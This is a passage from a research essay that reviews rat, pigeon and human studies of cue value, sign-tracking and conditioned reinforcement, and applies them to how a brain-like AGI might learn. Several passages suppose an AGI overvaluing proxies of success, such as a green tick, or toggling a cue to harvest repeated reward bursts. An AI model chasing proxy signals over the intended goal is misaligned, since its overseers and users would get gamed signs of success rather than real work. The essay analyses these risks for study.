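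The first premise is about cues that reliably precede a reward, but in PVLV an unreliable cue gains value too. In a tutorial simulation on pkg.go.dev, one cue is always followed by a reward and another is followed by one half the time. After training, the second cue causes a dopamine burst of about 0.5, half that of the first. Dopamine then bursts by about 0.5 if the reward comes and pauses by about −0.5 if it doesn't, so the value of the second cue is correct on average.

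Early in training, an unreliable cue causes as large a dopamine burst as a reliable one, because missing rewards cause no pause in dopamine firing until the system has learned to expect them. The system can therefore overvalue a proxy until further experience corrects the mistake. An AGI that encountered an unreliable sign of success only a few times might never get that correction.

Redundant cues also gain a little value, because blocking is incomplete both in recordings from dopamine neurons and in the PVLV simulation. The reward still produces some change in the amygdala, which gives the added cue its value. This makes the first premise somewhat stronger than the simple Rescorla-Wagner rule would suggest.

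### Value for each kind of reward

PVLV splits a cue's value across separate units, whereas a standard TD learner stores it as a single number. The 2020 model has units for four kinds of reward and four kinds of punishment, so a cue for food and a cue for water activate different neurons. The model adds the rewards together only on the way to the dopamine neurons.

In experiments with flavoured milk, an animal first learns that one cue predicts chocolate milk. The experimenter then adds a second cue and replaces the chocolate milk with vanilla milk that the animal likes equally well. A learner that tracks only total value has no prediction error, so it should learn nothing about the second cue. Animals do learn about it in some experiments, but not in others. PVLV produces this learning because the first cue activates the chocolate neurons while the new milk activates the vanilla neurons.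 Together they cause a larger rise than the expected milk would have, and that rise produces dopamine.

Separate storage means that the amygdala retains a record of which reward gave a proxy cue its value. The system could in principle use this record to lower the value of every food cue at once when the animal is full. Dopamine carries no such record, so a burst strengthens an action equally whether a food cue or a water cue caused it.

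The 2020 model does not use this possibility. Its inputs represent cues, contexts, time, rewards and punishments, but not hunger or any other drive. PVLV therefore gives value to what precedes a primary reward, and a designer has to add the link to drives. The designer could reduce the food input when the animal is full, which would change later learning but leave the lever's existing connections as they were. Alternatively, the designer could reduce the activity of the food neurons themselves, which would lower the lever's value immediately. A brain-like AGI might keep wanting a proxy or lose interest in it depending on which method its builders chose.

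### Rises without falls

Because of rectification, a rise in amygdala activity causes a burst but a fall does not cause a pause. Mollick and colleagues included rectification partly because amygdala activity drops at the end of every reward, and a pause then would counteract the learning that the reward had just produced. TD models usually avoid this problem by treating the reward as the end of the episode. Mollick and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry reflects an emphasis on progress towards goals.

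The asymmetry could also let an AGI collect one burst after another by switching a cue on and off. If the cue is a green tick with a value of 0.8, then in TD learning without discounting, switching it on produces an error of +0.8 and switching it off produces an error of −0.8, so the AGI gains nothing overall. In PVLV's amygdala pathway, switching it on produces a burst of 0.8 and switching it off produces nothing.

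Mollick and colleagues did not simulate this case, but other parts of their model would gradually shrink the tick's dopamine burst. Each tick would set up an expectation of praise, and when the praise didn't come, the habenula would cause a pause in dopamine firing. Repeated pauses would train the amygdala neurons that represent missing praise, and these neurons would counteract the burst.

But this correction depends on knowing when the praise is due, and Mollick and colleagues weakened the model's timing signals for longer delays to match recordings from monkeys. This weakened the expectation of reward considerably, but the burst at the cue much less. If the same were true of an AGI, the proxies that came longest before their rewards would keep most of their pull and receive the least correction. Because they chose the weakening to fit the data, the model's result is a consequence of their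 hypothesis and not independent evidence for it.

### Why a cue does not reinforce itself

If cues trigger dopamine and dopamine strengthens the cues' connections, a runaway feedback loop could form. The lever would cause a burst, the burst would strengthen the lever's connections, and the next burst would be larger. Eventually the connections would reach their maximum, regardless of the food's value. The lever would then be an extreme proxy, since its value would no longer depend on any reward.

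The 2020 model prevents this through timing. A connection can change only if the cue was active one step earlier. The lever's burst comes in the step when the lever appears, so the lever was not yet active one step earlier. By the next step the lever's connection could change, but amygdala activity has stopped rising and the burst is over. The safeguard depends on both the delay and the burst being brief. Mollick and colleagues base the delay on evidence that a cue must usually come at least 50 to 100 milliseconds before a reward for an animal to learn to associate the two.

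The 2007 version had a stricter safeguard. Its cue system learned only when a primary reward was present or expected:

Δw = ε × (PVe − LVe) × x if PVe or PVi exceeds a threshold, and otherwise Δw = 0

PVe is the primary reward that arrives, PVi is the reward the primary value system predicts, LVe is the value the cue system currently assigns to the cue, and x is the cue's activity. When the lever appears, there is no food and none is due yet, so the lever's value doesn't change. When food arrives, the lever's value moves towards the food's value. If food is due but doesn't arrive, PVe is 0 and the lever's value falls.

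Dopamine does not appear in this rule, so the dopamine burst that a cue triggers cannot add value to that cue or any other. O'Reilly and colleagues wanted primary rewards to have the "final say" over everything the system learned. They attributed learning from other cues to the basolateral amygdala, which the 2007 model did not include. They expected chains of more than two cues to be weak or nonexistent.

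The 2007 version also had a slower component that learned to cancel the dopamine bursts triggered by familiar cues. O'Reilly and colleagues warned that without it, a valued cue would keep reinforcing the same actions until the system had massively overlearned them. The 2020 pseudocode for computing dopamine has no matching term. Hazy and colleagues still did not let cue-triggered dopamine train the central amygdala. They also let new stimuli trigger bursts to encourage exploration, so in their version a cue could trigger dopamine without any link to a reward.

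In the 2020 version, the timing safeguard replaced the ban. A lever still can't strengthen itself, but if a light comes on at least 100 milliseconds before the lever, the lever's burst can help give the light value. The model can now learn from chains of cues, as animals can, but primary rewards no longer control every step of the learning. In an AGI of this kind, the first premise would extend to some predictors of predictors, such as a progress bar that usually fills up just before the green tick.

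### If dopamine is not a prediction error

PVLV departs from TD learning but still treats phasic dopamine as a reward prediction error, which doesn't describe all dopamine neurons well. Some respond to any intense stimulus before they respond to its value. A small group seems to burst at painful events, although these cells may not all be dopamine neurons. Mollick and colleagues include such a group in their model, but nothing else in the model uses its output.

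Jeong and colleagues (2022) raised a more fundamental objection. They argued for a rival theory in which the brain works backwards from a reward to its cause, and dopamine release only sometimes resembles a prediction error.

The two theories can differ on how strongly to link a cue to a reward. Suppose an AGI sees 200 ticks and receives praise 60 times, and a tick comes shortly before the praise 50 of those times. Praise follows 25% of the ticks, so PVLV would eventually give a tick about a quarter of the value of praise. A backward learner starts from the share of praise that came after a tick, which is 83%, and has to correct for how common ticks are in general. If it corrected too little, it could give a poor predictor too much importance.

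Some of the evidence against standard TD learning is consistent with PVLV. In the February 2026 study of reward spacing, the dopamine response to a cue emerged well before the pause at a missing reward. PVLV predicts this gap because the amygdala learns about the cue before the striatum learns to expect the reward. In the worked example, the dopamine burst to the lever is 0.73 on trial 3, when a missing pellet would cause a pause of only 0.19. PVLV accounts less well for the study's main finding, that the time between rewards controls the speed of learning, because none of its learning rules includes that time.

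If Jeong and colleagues are right, the striatal half of PVLV is seriously undermined, because its learning rule depends on dopamine signaling whether reward was above or below what the animal expected. The amygdala half would be less affected. There, the food itself activates the food neurons, and this activity teaches the amygdala about the lever. Dopamine mostly changes how fast the amygdala learns. The lever could still come to activate the food neurons and trigger a dopamine burst, but we could no longer conclude that the size of the burst measures how much reward to expect.

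The first premise therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. A cue linked with a primary reward would come to activate the brain's representation of that reward and trigger dopamine, but this might not amount to an accurate estimate of the cue's value. The dispute would matter even less for an AGI whose builders copied PVLV directly, because they would have programmed its dopamine signal to be a prediction error. Its cues would gain value regardless of what dopamine does in rats.

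## Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

An animal could know that a lever predicts food and still ignore the lever. Premise 2 therefore needs evidence that a cue's value changes what the animal does. The most direct evidence would be an animal that approaches the cue even though it gains nothing by doing so.

### Autoshaping

Experimenters used to teach a pigeon to peck a key, a small disc on the wall of its chamber, by rewarding movements that came closer and closer to a peck. Brown and Jenkins (1968), in *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck*, found that this training was unnecessary. They lit the key briefly and then gave the bird food, whatever it had done. After repeated pairings, the pigeons reliably pecked the key. Comparison groups showed that the pecking depended on the light coming before the food.

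The pecks didn't produce the food, but food often followed them, so accidental reinforcement might explain them, as it might explain the rituals of Skinner's pigeons. In *Sign-Tracking* (1974), Eliot Hearst and Herbert Jenkins arranged for pecking to make the birds miss food. They put the key at one end of a box about six feet long and the food in the middle, and gave the birds only a few seconds to eat. The pigeons still ran to the light, pecked it, and ran back too late to get all of their grain, though they would have eaten more if they had waited by the food.

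These pigeons still got some grain after pecking. In *Auto-Maintenance in the Pigeon*, David and Harriet Williams (1969) prevented this with an omission rule, under which any peck turned off the light and cancelled the food. Many birds kept pecking and losing food, which accidental reinforcement can't easily explain.

A simple calculation shows how the habit can sustain itself while the pigeon never learns that pecking cancels the food. Suppose a pigeon's chance of pecking on any trial equals the light's value, V, and a portion of grain is worth 1. Food then arrives on a fraction 1 − V of the trials. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, V stops changing on average when it equals that fraction, so it settles at 0.5. The pigeon pecks on half of the trials and loses half of its food. A more excitable pigeon, whose chance of pecking is twice V, settles at a V of one third and loses two thirds of its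 food.

An omission rule should therefore reduce pecking even in a bird that learns nothing about the consequences of pecking, because each cancelled meal weakens the link between light and food. To show that the bird has learned what its pecks do, an experimenter would have to compare it with a second bird that gets food on the same trials whether or not it pecks.

Under an omission rule, pecking does often fall, and sometimes it shifts to another place. Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006) reported a clear reduction in *Negative Automaintenance Omission Training Is Effective*, which disputes the usual reading of the Williams experiment. Barrera (1974), in *Centrifugal Selection of Signal-Directed Pecking*, found that pigeons shifted their pecks off the key and onto the wall around it. The Williamses also found that a second key, which the birds could peck without losing food, could draw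 pecks away from the key that cancelled it.

So pigeons can learn from the consequences of their pecks. But a bird that pecks the wall beside the light has changed where it pecks without losing interest in the light. An AGI that worked the same way might keep turning its camera towards a green tick even if looking at the tick delayed the praise. If it learned anything from the delay, it might learn to look just beside the tick.

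### How researchers score a rat

Not every animal approaches the cue. Meyer and colleagues recall that Karl Zener noticed this in the 1930s, when he rang a bell before feeding dogs that were free to move. Some dogs took a step towards the bell and then backed up to eat. Others glanced at the bell and fixed their eyes on the food pan, and still others looked back and forth between the two.

Laboratories now measure the difference with the Pavlovian conditioned approach index, which runs from −1 (only goal-tracking) to +1 (only sign-tracking). It averages three scores for what a rat does during the eight seconds when the lever is out:

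- response bias = (lever presses − cup entries) / (lever presses + cup entries)
- probability difference = share of trials with a press − share of trials with a cup entry
- latency score = (average time to reach the cup − average time to reach the lever) / 8

Suppose a rat presses the lever 90 times and enters the cup 10 times in a session of 25 trials on the fourth day of training. Its response bias is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.80. If it presses on 24 trials and enters the cup on 6, the probability difference is 0.96 − 0.24 = 0.72. If it takes 1.6 seconds on average to reach the lever and 6.8 to reach the cup, the latency score is (6.8 − 1.6)/8 = 0.65. The score for the day is the average of these three, about 0.72. The index averages the scores for the fourth and fifth days, so if the rat scores 0.80 on the fifth day, its index is 0.76.

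Meyer and colleagues call a rat a sign-tracker if it scores 0.5 or above and a goal-tracker if it scores −0.5 or below. They chose these limits, which they describe as "somewhat arbitrary", after looking at 370 rats trial by trial. Rats beyond the limits made only presses or only cup entries in most trials, while rats between them usually did both within the same eight seconds. By the fifth day the scores form two clusters, but many rats lie between them, so the two types are the ends of a continuum.

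The three scores correlate above 0.90 late in training. This is limited support because all three describe the same choice between lever and cup, and they would agree even if that choice reflected no underlying difference between rats. Lever pressing correlated only weakly (−0.25) with how often a rat visited the cup between trials, which is more informative because it makes general restlessness an unlikely explanation.

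Meyer's rats split into three groups of similar size, but other samples do not. Fitzpatrick, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2013) compared male rats of one common laboratory strain from two suppliers. Rats from Harlan included more sign-trackers than goal-trackers, while rats from Charles River included more goal-trackers. Colonies from the same supplier also differed, and the Harlan colonies differed genetically. A laboratory's results could therefore change if it ordered rats from a different colony, even from the same supplier.

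### Dopamine in the two kinds of rat

Flagel and colleagues used these differences to test what dopamine signals. If it signals prediction errors, sign-trackers and goal-trackers that have learned equally well that the lever predicts food should show the same pattern of dopamine responses. If it reflects how attractive the lever has become, the dopamine response to the lever should grow more in sign-trackers.

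The rats came from two lines that a laboratory had bred for 20 generations according to how much each rat moved around in an unfamiliar place. The breeders hadn't selected for sign-tracking, but the active line (high responders) consistently sign-tracks and the inactive line (low responders) consistently goal-tracks. In a behavioural experiment with ten rats from each line, the high responders learned to approach the lever about as fast as the low responders learned to approach the cup.

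In five other rats from each line, the researchers placed a fine carbon electrode in the core of the nucleus accumbens and measured dopamine release over six daily sessions. In another experiment, they gave rats flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors, during the first seven sessions and tested them without it in the eighth. The drug-free session matters because a drug can stop an animal from performing a response it has learned.

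| Measure | High responders (sign-trackers) | Low responders (goal-trackers) |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine release at the lever | Rose with training | No reliable rise |
| Dopamine release at the food | Fell with training | Persisted |
| Variation in release at the lever explained by trial number | 14% | 0.3% |
| Drug-free test after seven sessions on flupenthixol | No sign-tracking | Normal goal-tracking |

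During the drugged sessions, both lines responded less than usual. In the eighth session, which was drug-free, the low responders matched rats that had never had the drug, so they must have been learning while drugged. The high responders still didn't sign-track. Flagel and colleagues concluded that dopamine contributes selectively to a kind of learning that gives cues incentive salience, rather than being a universal teaching signal. Incentive salience, a term from addiction research, is the property that makes a cue grab an animal's attention and makes the animal want it.

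The bred lines also differ in other ways. High responders have poorer impulse control, more spontaneous dopamine activity and a larger dopamine response to food before any training. Flagel and colleagues therefore repeated the recordings in ordinary rats, six sign-trackers and five goal-trackers, and found the same two patterns. Some of these rats had four more sessions, and the differences remained. Recordings of single neurons partly support these results. *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns of Nucleus Accumbens Activity* reports that the response of accumbens neurons to food fell sharply in sign-trackers, beginning in the first session, but not in goal-trackers.

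The argument's weakest assumption is that the two lines learned equally well. The lines didn't differ significantly in how fast their responses grew, but one comparison came close (P = 0.08), and a sample of ten rats per line could easily miss a moderate difference. Counting lever presses in one line and cup entries in the other is also an indirect way to compare how strongly the rats in each line expect food.

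Later work also casts doubt on the idea that goal-tracking needs no dopamine. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking and goal-tracking responses* (2019) used a lever, which rats approach, and a clicking sound, during which they go to the cup. Learning to approach the lever required both main types of dopamine receptor, D1 and D2, while learning to go to the cup required D1 but not D2. Flupenthixol blocks both types, so this difference alone can't explain why Flagel's low responders learned normally. The different cues and those rats' unusual breeding might help explain it.

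There is better agreement that sign-tracking is more sensitive than goal-tracking to dopamine disruption. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, reports that using light to silence midbrain dopamine neurons only while the cue was present disrupted the learning of sign-tracking but spared goal-tracking. This timing makes a general loss of energy an unlikely explanation.

A cue can predict food for two animals but strongly attract only one of them, which is the important result for premise 2. An estimate of future reward has to be connected to approach somehow, and that connection differs between animals. A brain-like AGI might likewise know exactly what a green tick predicts without being drawn to it.

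### Models of the difference

A standard TD model has one value for the lever, so it can't explain why two rats with similar expectations go to different places. Modellers have tried to fix this by adding a second route from the lever to behaviour, or by changing how the model describes dopamine production in the brain.

Mollick and colleagues take the latter approach in PVLV. They introduce the model by assigning sign-tracking to the amygdala and goal-tracking to the ventral striatum, but Simulation 1d, which models the two types, doesn't test this assignment. In it, they keep the amygdala's strength the same and make two changes to the inputs of the ventral striatum. The simulated sign-tracker gets a sharper signal of when food is due, so patch neurons in the ventral striatum cancel more of the dopamine burst at the food. It also gets a stronger connection from the lever to matrix neurons,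 another group in the ventral striatum. These respond as soon as the lever appears and inhibit the habenula, which allows a larger dopamine burst.

The simulated dopamine resembles Flagel's recordings, but the striatum plays a larger role in the sign-tracker, which is hard to reconcile with the original assignment. The simulation also produces only dopamine signals and doesn't model a rat choosing between a lever and a cup, so it doesn't explain how dopamine would lead to approach. Mollick and colleagues present the idea as speculation. They base it on the eight-second delay in Flagel's task, which is long enough to weaken timing signals, and on two monkeys in an earlier study whose dopamine neurons seemed to differ in sensitivity to delay.

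Kaveri and Nakahara (2014), in *Dual Reward Prediction Components Yield Pavlovian Sign- and Goal-Tracking*, give the lever two kinds of value. The sign component, Vs, belongs to the lever itself. The goal component, Vg, belongs to the memory of food that the lever brings to mind. The animal's total expectation is Vs + Vg, while its behaviour depends on the difference:

chance of approaching the lever = 1 / (1 + e^(−5(Vs − Vg)))

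A rat with a Vs of 0.7 and a Vg of 0.2 approaches the lever 92% of the time, while a rat with those values swapped approaches it 8% of the time. Both rats expect the same amount of food, 0.9, but a moderate difference in how that expectation is split between Vs and Vg produces an almost exclusive preference.

The memory of food, m, follows a rule that doesn't use the TD error:

m ← m + η(R − m)

R is 1 if food comes on that trial and 0 if it doesn't. Kaveri and Nakahara set η to 0.2 for goal-trackers and 0.01 for sign-trackers. After one session of 25 pairings, m is over 0.99 in a goal-tracker and about 0.22 in a sign-tracker. They reversed the two rates for learning from the TD error, so that sign-trackers learn quickly from dopamine and goal-trackers slowly. When they switched off learning from the TD error for seven simulated sessions and then restored it, goal-tracking appeared quickly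 and sign-tracking didn't, as in Flagel's drug experiment. Since they gave the two groups different learning rates from the start, the model shows that such a difference would be enough to produce these results, but not that real rats have it.

The model distinguishes two cases that matter for an AGI. A system that values the tick through Vg thinks of praise when it sees the tick, so it could notice that it no longer wants praise. Valuing the tick through Vs involves no thought of praise, so the system would not have that chance to notice.

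Lesaint and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*, combine a planner with a habit-like learner. The planner knows that food arrives in the cup and calculates the advantage, A, of each action over the best one available. The other system learns from dopamine and attaches a cached value, V, to each object that the rat can approach. The score for approaching an object is

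score = (1 − ω)A + ωV

where ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight that a particular rat gives to cached values. Sign-trackers have a larger ω than goal-trackers.

The second system puts the cup at a disadvantage because the cup stays in the chamber between trials. Each time a rat checks it between trials and finds nothing, the cup's cached value falls. The lever retracts, so its cached value doesn't fall in this way. Suppose that approaching the lever is a detour with an A of −0.2, while going to the cup has an A of 0. Suppose also that the lever's cached value is 0.8, and that the cup's is 0.5 after long gaps between trials and 0.75 after short ones.

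| ω | Gap between trials | Score for lever | Score for cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Long | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | Short | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | Long | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | Short | −0.10 | 0.075 |

The rat with the low ω prefers the cup in both cases. The rat with the high ω prefers the lever after long gaps and the cup after short ones. The model therefore predicts that longer gaps should produce more sign-tracking, a prediction that nobody had built into it to fit Flagel's data.

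Lee, Gentry and colleagues (2018) confirmed this in *Manipulating the Revision of Reward Value during the Intertrial Interval Increases Sign Tracking and Dopamine Release*. With longer gaps between trials, rats paid more attention to the lever and released more dopamine when it appeared, but they also kept releasing dopamine in response to the food after they had learned the task. With shorter gaps, rats mostly went to the cup, and their dopamine response to the food disappeared.

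Flagel and colleagues had found the opposite, with the response to food persisting in goal-trackers. So a goal-tracking rat can show the classic prediction-error pattern, and changes in the dopamine response to food don't reliably identify the type of rat. Lesaint's model can accommodate this, because its prediction error when food arrives depends on how far the cup's value has fallen between trials. The results are harder to explain with PVLV, which doesn't model the time between trials. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking vs. goal-tracking behaviour* notes that there are many other interpretations of sign-tracking, so one successful prediction doesn't establish which is correct.

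If Lesaint's model is roughly right, the builders of a brain-like AGI should worry mainly about ω. They could set it low so that the system relied on its planner wherever the planner had an answer. But a low ω requires more computation, and it gives no protection where the planner uses cached values to judge the end points of its plans.

### Lesions of the amygdala

PVLV makes a prediction about sign-tracking that is easier to test than Simulation 1d. In the model, a cue's value reaches the dopamine neurons through the central amygdala, so Mollick and colleagues infer that damage there should considerably reduce sign-tracking. They rely on a study by Gallagher, Graham and Holland (*The amygdala central nucleus and appetitive Pavlovian conditioning*, 1990), who trained rats with such damage to associate cues with food. The rats had trouble learning to orient towards the cues, but still learned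 the behaviour that food itself produces.

Eight years before Mollick and colleagues published their prediction, Chang, Wheeler and Holland (2012) directly tested whether approaching and pressing a lever is a stronger version of orienting towards it, in *Effects of lesions of the amygdala central nucleus on autoshaped lever pressing*. Sugar followed one lever and never the other, whether or not the rats pressed. Rats with a damaged central amygdala learned to press the first lever and ignore the second about as quickly as intact rats.

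The lesions did impair the same rats in a later test of whether a cue for reward makes an animal work harder at something it has already learned to do. The failure to find an effect on lever pressing therefore can't be due to lesions that missed their target. It counts against PVLV's prediction, at least for levers, and it shows that brain damage can weaken a cue's power to energise other actions without weakening its power to attract an animal.

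Other parts of the circuit matter more for approach. In a companion experiment, Chang, Wheeler and Holland (2012) found that damage to the nucleus accumbens impaired sign-tracking early in training, while damage to the basolateral amygdala lowered the final level of sign-tracking (*Roles of nucleus accumbens and basolateral amygdala in autoshaped lever pressing*). Kochli, Keefer and colleagues (2020) describe signalling between these two regions as necessary for sign-tracking but not for goal-tracking (*Basolateral Amygdala to Nucleus Accumbens Communication*).

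In PVLV, the basolateral amygdala already sends signals to the matrix neurons of the ventral striatum and helps them learn. A revised PVLV could use this route to carry the cue's value to behaviour and use the central amygdala for something else. The model's first step, in which the basolateral amygdala links the lever with food, would stay the same. Its account of how the value then reaches the dopamine neurons would need more work if dopamine is to explain approach.

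The central amygdala can still make a cue more attractive even if approach doesn't depend on this region. Mahler and Berridge (2009) stimulated opioid receptors there, and rats became more strongly attracted to the cue they already preferred, which was the lever for some and the food cup for others. This added attraction may be unnecessary in a simple task where one lever predicts food and the other doesn't.

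Evidence from habenula lesions presents another difficulty. *The habenula governs the attribution of incentive salience to reward predictive cues* compared ten intact rats with eight in which the bundle of fibres carrying the habenula's output had been cut. The two groups approached the cue equally often in the first few sessions, but the rats with lesions then came to approach it much more. In Simulation 1d, matrix neurons enlarge the burst at the lever by inhibiting the habenula. Disconnecting the habenula would remove this influence, so we would expect less sign-tracking. But the lesion may also free dopamine neurons from constant inhibition, which would increase sign-tracking, and the bundle has targets besides dopamine neurons.

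### The cue and the schedule

Sign-tracking depends on the cue as well as the rat, though much of the research treats it as a trait of the rat. Meyer, Cogan and Robinson (2014) compared a lever with a tone in *The Form of a Conditioned Stimulus*. The rats differed in their response to the lever in the usual way, but all of them, including those that sign-tracked the lever, learned to go to the food cup during the tone.

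An animal's failure to approach a cue is poor evidence that the cue doesn't motivate it, because some cues can't be approached. A tone fills the whole chamber, so a sign-tracker that goes to the cup during a tone may still value the tone as much as it values the lever. In a brain-like AGI, a green tick in a fixed place on a screen could attract the camera, while a pleasant change in a user's tone of voice might affect the system just as much without moving the camera.

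Goal-trackers may also be attracted to cues. The food cup is associated with food too, and Mahler and Berridge describe rats that nibble and sniff whichever object they prefer, whether lever or cup. A goal-tracker might just be waiting for a pellet, or it might be attracted to the cup as other rats are to the lever, and the index doesn't distinguish between the two.

Rats' scores change with training, so whether a rat is labelled a sign-tracker or a goal-tracker depends partly on when the experimenter stops. On the first day, Meyer's rats leaned towards goal-tracking, probably because they had already spent a day or two learning to collect pellets from the cup. Many became sign-trackers later in the week. Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020) note in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity of Sign- and Goal-Tracking Rats* that goal-trackers turn more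 to the lever with longer training.

Anselme, Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Reward Uncertainty Enhances Incentive Salience Attribution as Sign-Tracking*, varied whether food followed the lever and how many pellets came. Surprisingly, rats approached the lever more when the outcome was uncertain, especially when both the probability and the amount varied. In a second experiment, sign-tracking increased when a lever that had reliably predicted food became unreliable.

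This is evidence against the idea that approach simply reflects a cue's value, because both TD learning and PVLV give an unreliable cue less value, so it should attract the rat less. One possible explanation is that animals tend to pay attention to cues whose meaning they are still unsure of, and this attention adds to the attraction produced by value. An AGI modeled closely on animal brains might be most attracted to the signs of success it found least reliable. For example, a reviewer who only sometimes praised good work could make the tick more attractive to the AGI than one who always praised it.

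### Sign-tracking in people

In people, researchers usually measure where someone looks. Schad and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociating Neural Learning Signals in Human Sign- and Goal-Trackers*, showed 129 men pictures that predicted money, with the reward appearing elsewhere on the screen. Some men tended to look at the picture, and others at the place where the reward would appear. The researchers also measured the men's pupil size and scanned their brains.

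Sign-trackers showed a brain signal that resembled a reward prediction error, which the researchers could not detect in goal-trackers. Goal-trackers showed a stronger signal of surprise about what had happened, separate from how good it was, which a learner needs to build a model of its world. Gaze and pupil size followed cached value in sign-trackers, but followed a world model's predictions more closely in goal-trackers. This fits Lesaint's division between a habit-like learner and a planner. The scans also give some independent support to a grouping based on gaze.

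But looking at a picture is much weaker evidence of attraction than running six feet and missing a meal. People lose nothing by looking, and they also look at pictures to find out what they mean. The sample was all male. Brain scans measure blood flow, so they can't establish that the prediction-error signal came from dopamine, and a signal that researchers fail to detect in one group may be present but weaker.

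In *The Propensity to Sign-Track Is Associated with Externalizing Behavior and Distinct Patterns of Reward-Related Brain Activation in Youth*, Colaizzi and colleagues (2023) came closer to the rat experiments by giving children a lever to approach. Children who sign-tracked tended to have more problems with impulsive or disruptive behaviour. However, a child may handle a lever because it is interesting or because they believe pressing it helps, and instructions can quickly change that belief. To establish that human sign-tracking is a stable trait, researchers would have to retest the same people weeks later with different cues, and check that those who had approached the lever also looked longest at the picture.

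## Cues that reinforce behaviour on their own

A rat may run to a lever only because animals approach signs of food, much as they approach food itself. Premise 2 also requires that a cue can maintain the actions that produce it. If a cue could do this, an animal would learn a new action just to make it appear.

### The new-response test

In the standard experiment, the experimenter first pairs a cue with food repeatedly, regardless of what the animal does, as in a sign-tracking experiment. The experimenter then removes the food and gives the animal a new action that produces only the cue. If the animal performs this action more often than a similar action with no effect, the cue is a conditioned reinforcer.

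Meyer, Cogan and Robinson (2014) used this test in their comparison of levers and tones. Rats received 25 pairings a day for five days. The experimenters then took out the food cup and installed two ports that a rat could poke with its nose. A poke into the active port produced the cue for three seconds, and a poke into the other did nothing. The session lasted 40 minutes.

Poking is better evidence than approach that the cue reinforces behaviour on its own. The rat pokes while the cue is absent, so the cue can't be drawing it to the port. No pellet has ever followed a poke, which rules out the accidental reinforcement that complicated the pigeon experiments. Pokes at the inactive port show how much the rat would poke out of restlessness.

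The test still has two weaknesses. Rats will do some work for a light or sound that has never come with food, because it is a change. An experimenter can measure this effect with a control group that gets the cue and the food at unrelated times. Meyer, Cogan and Robinson omitted that group because earlier studies had repeatedly found that such cues do not become attractive to rats. The rats may also poke because they expect food to follow the cue, as Rigoli points out. Removing the food cup makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

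### Which rats will work for a cue

Terry Robinson and Shelly Flagel (2009) gave the test to sign-trackers and goal-trackers. A poke produced only two seconds of the lever. According to Lesaint and colleagues, both types preferred the active port, but sign-trackers poked it significantly more than goal-trackers did. Lesaint's model explains this unchanged, because it already gives sign-trackers a higher cached value for approaching the lever. In the model, a sign-tracker pokes to get the lever back and handle it again.

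Counting pokes may understate the difference. *Incentive salience attribution, “sensation-seeking” and “novelty-seeking” are independent traits*, a study of a large, genetically varied sample of rats, notes that sign-trackers leave the port to play with the lever when it appears, so they have less time to poke. The study therefore combines pokes and lever contacts in one index. A rat's earlier tendency to sign-track explains about 15% of the variation in this index. Even this modest figure is partly circular, because lever contacts count towards both measures.

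The difference between the types mostly disappears when the cue is a tone. In the first of Meyer, Cogan and Robinson's experiments, 29 sign-trackers and 7 goal-trackers learned that a tone predicted food, and both groups later poked for the tone about equally. Seven goal-trackers are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but a later experiment with 80 sign-trackers and 65 goal-trackers, which also tested amphetamine, found no difference either. When rats had learned about the lever and the tone together, sign-trackers worked harder than goal-trackers for the lever but not for the tone.

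Sign-trackers and goal-trackers responded about equally in most of the results, but in one experiment, which used two sounds in sequence before each pellet, sign-trackers responded more overall. This may reflect a difference in general activity. Either way, goal-trackers that ignore the lever will still work for a tone.

Amphetamine, which raises dopamine levels, made both types of rat work harder for the tone and the lever, by similar amounts. How hard an animal works for a cue thus depends on its current state as well as what it has learned.

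### How long a cue can keep an animal working

In the simplest version of the test, animals soon lose interest because the cue's value falls each time it appears without food. Animals have worked much more in other versions.

In *Effectiveness of Token-Rewards for Chimpanzees* (1936), John Wolfe taught six young chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine. A white chip bought one grape, a blue chip two, and a brass chip nothing. The chimpanzees learned to prefer the chips that bought more, and they lifted a weighted lever to earn chips nearly as readily as to earn grapes. Some kept working even when they had to hold their chips for 20 minutes or more before spending them, but a delay of a few minutes stopped them when they had no chip to hold.

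These chips could always be exchanged for grapes, so the chimpanzees may have wanted them only for that purpose. Zimmerman (1957), in *Durable Secondary Reinforcement*, tested a cue without the primary reward. He taught thirsty rats that a buzzer signalled water, then made the water less and less reliable until it followed only about one buzzer in ten. Next he gave them a bar that sometimes sounded the buzzer but never delivered water, and rats pressed it more than a thousand times.

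If water follows one buzzer in ten, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that ten buzzers in a row will bring no water. The run would have to reach 22 buzzers before that chance fell below 10%. If the bar produced one buzzer for every 50 presses, a rat would have to press 1,100 times to hear 22 buzzers. Because of these two kinds of unreliability, Zimmerman's rats may have been slow to discover that the water had stopped. If so, their persistence does not show that they wanted the buzzer for itself.

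A second-order schedule works on a similar principle, but the animal still receives the primary reward. It gets a brief cue each time it completes a small task, and the reward only after completing many of these tasks. In one of Roger Kelleher's experiments (1966), pigeons received a flash of light for the first peck after each four-minute interval, and food only after 15 of these intervals. They kept pecking even though food came at most once an hour.

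In *Conditioned reinforcing properties of stimuli paired with self-administered cocaine, heroin or sucrose* (2004), Patricia Di Ciano and Barry Everitt tested cues for drugs as well as food. Their rats learned a new response for a light that had accompanied one of the three rewards, and kept responding for it in tests spread over about two months, with no drug or sucrose available. The sucrose result is the most relevant here because it shows that lasting conditioned reinforcement doesn't require a drug. However, a cue loses value mainly by appearing without its reward, so the number of unrewarded appearances is a better measure of its durability than the two months.

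### Less food, better signals

In *Suboptimal Choice Behavior by Pigeons*, Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall (2010) found that cues can lead an animal to choose an option that gives less food. Their pigeons chose between two keys and preferred the informative one. On 20% of trials, pecking that key produced a colour that was always followed by food ten seconds later. On the other 80%, it produced a colour that was never followed by food. The other key also produced one of two colours, but food followed each of them half the time.

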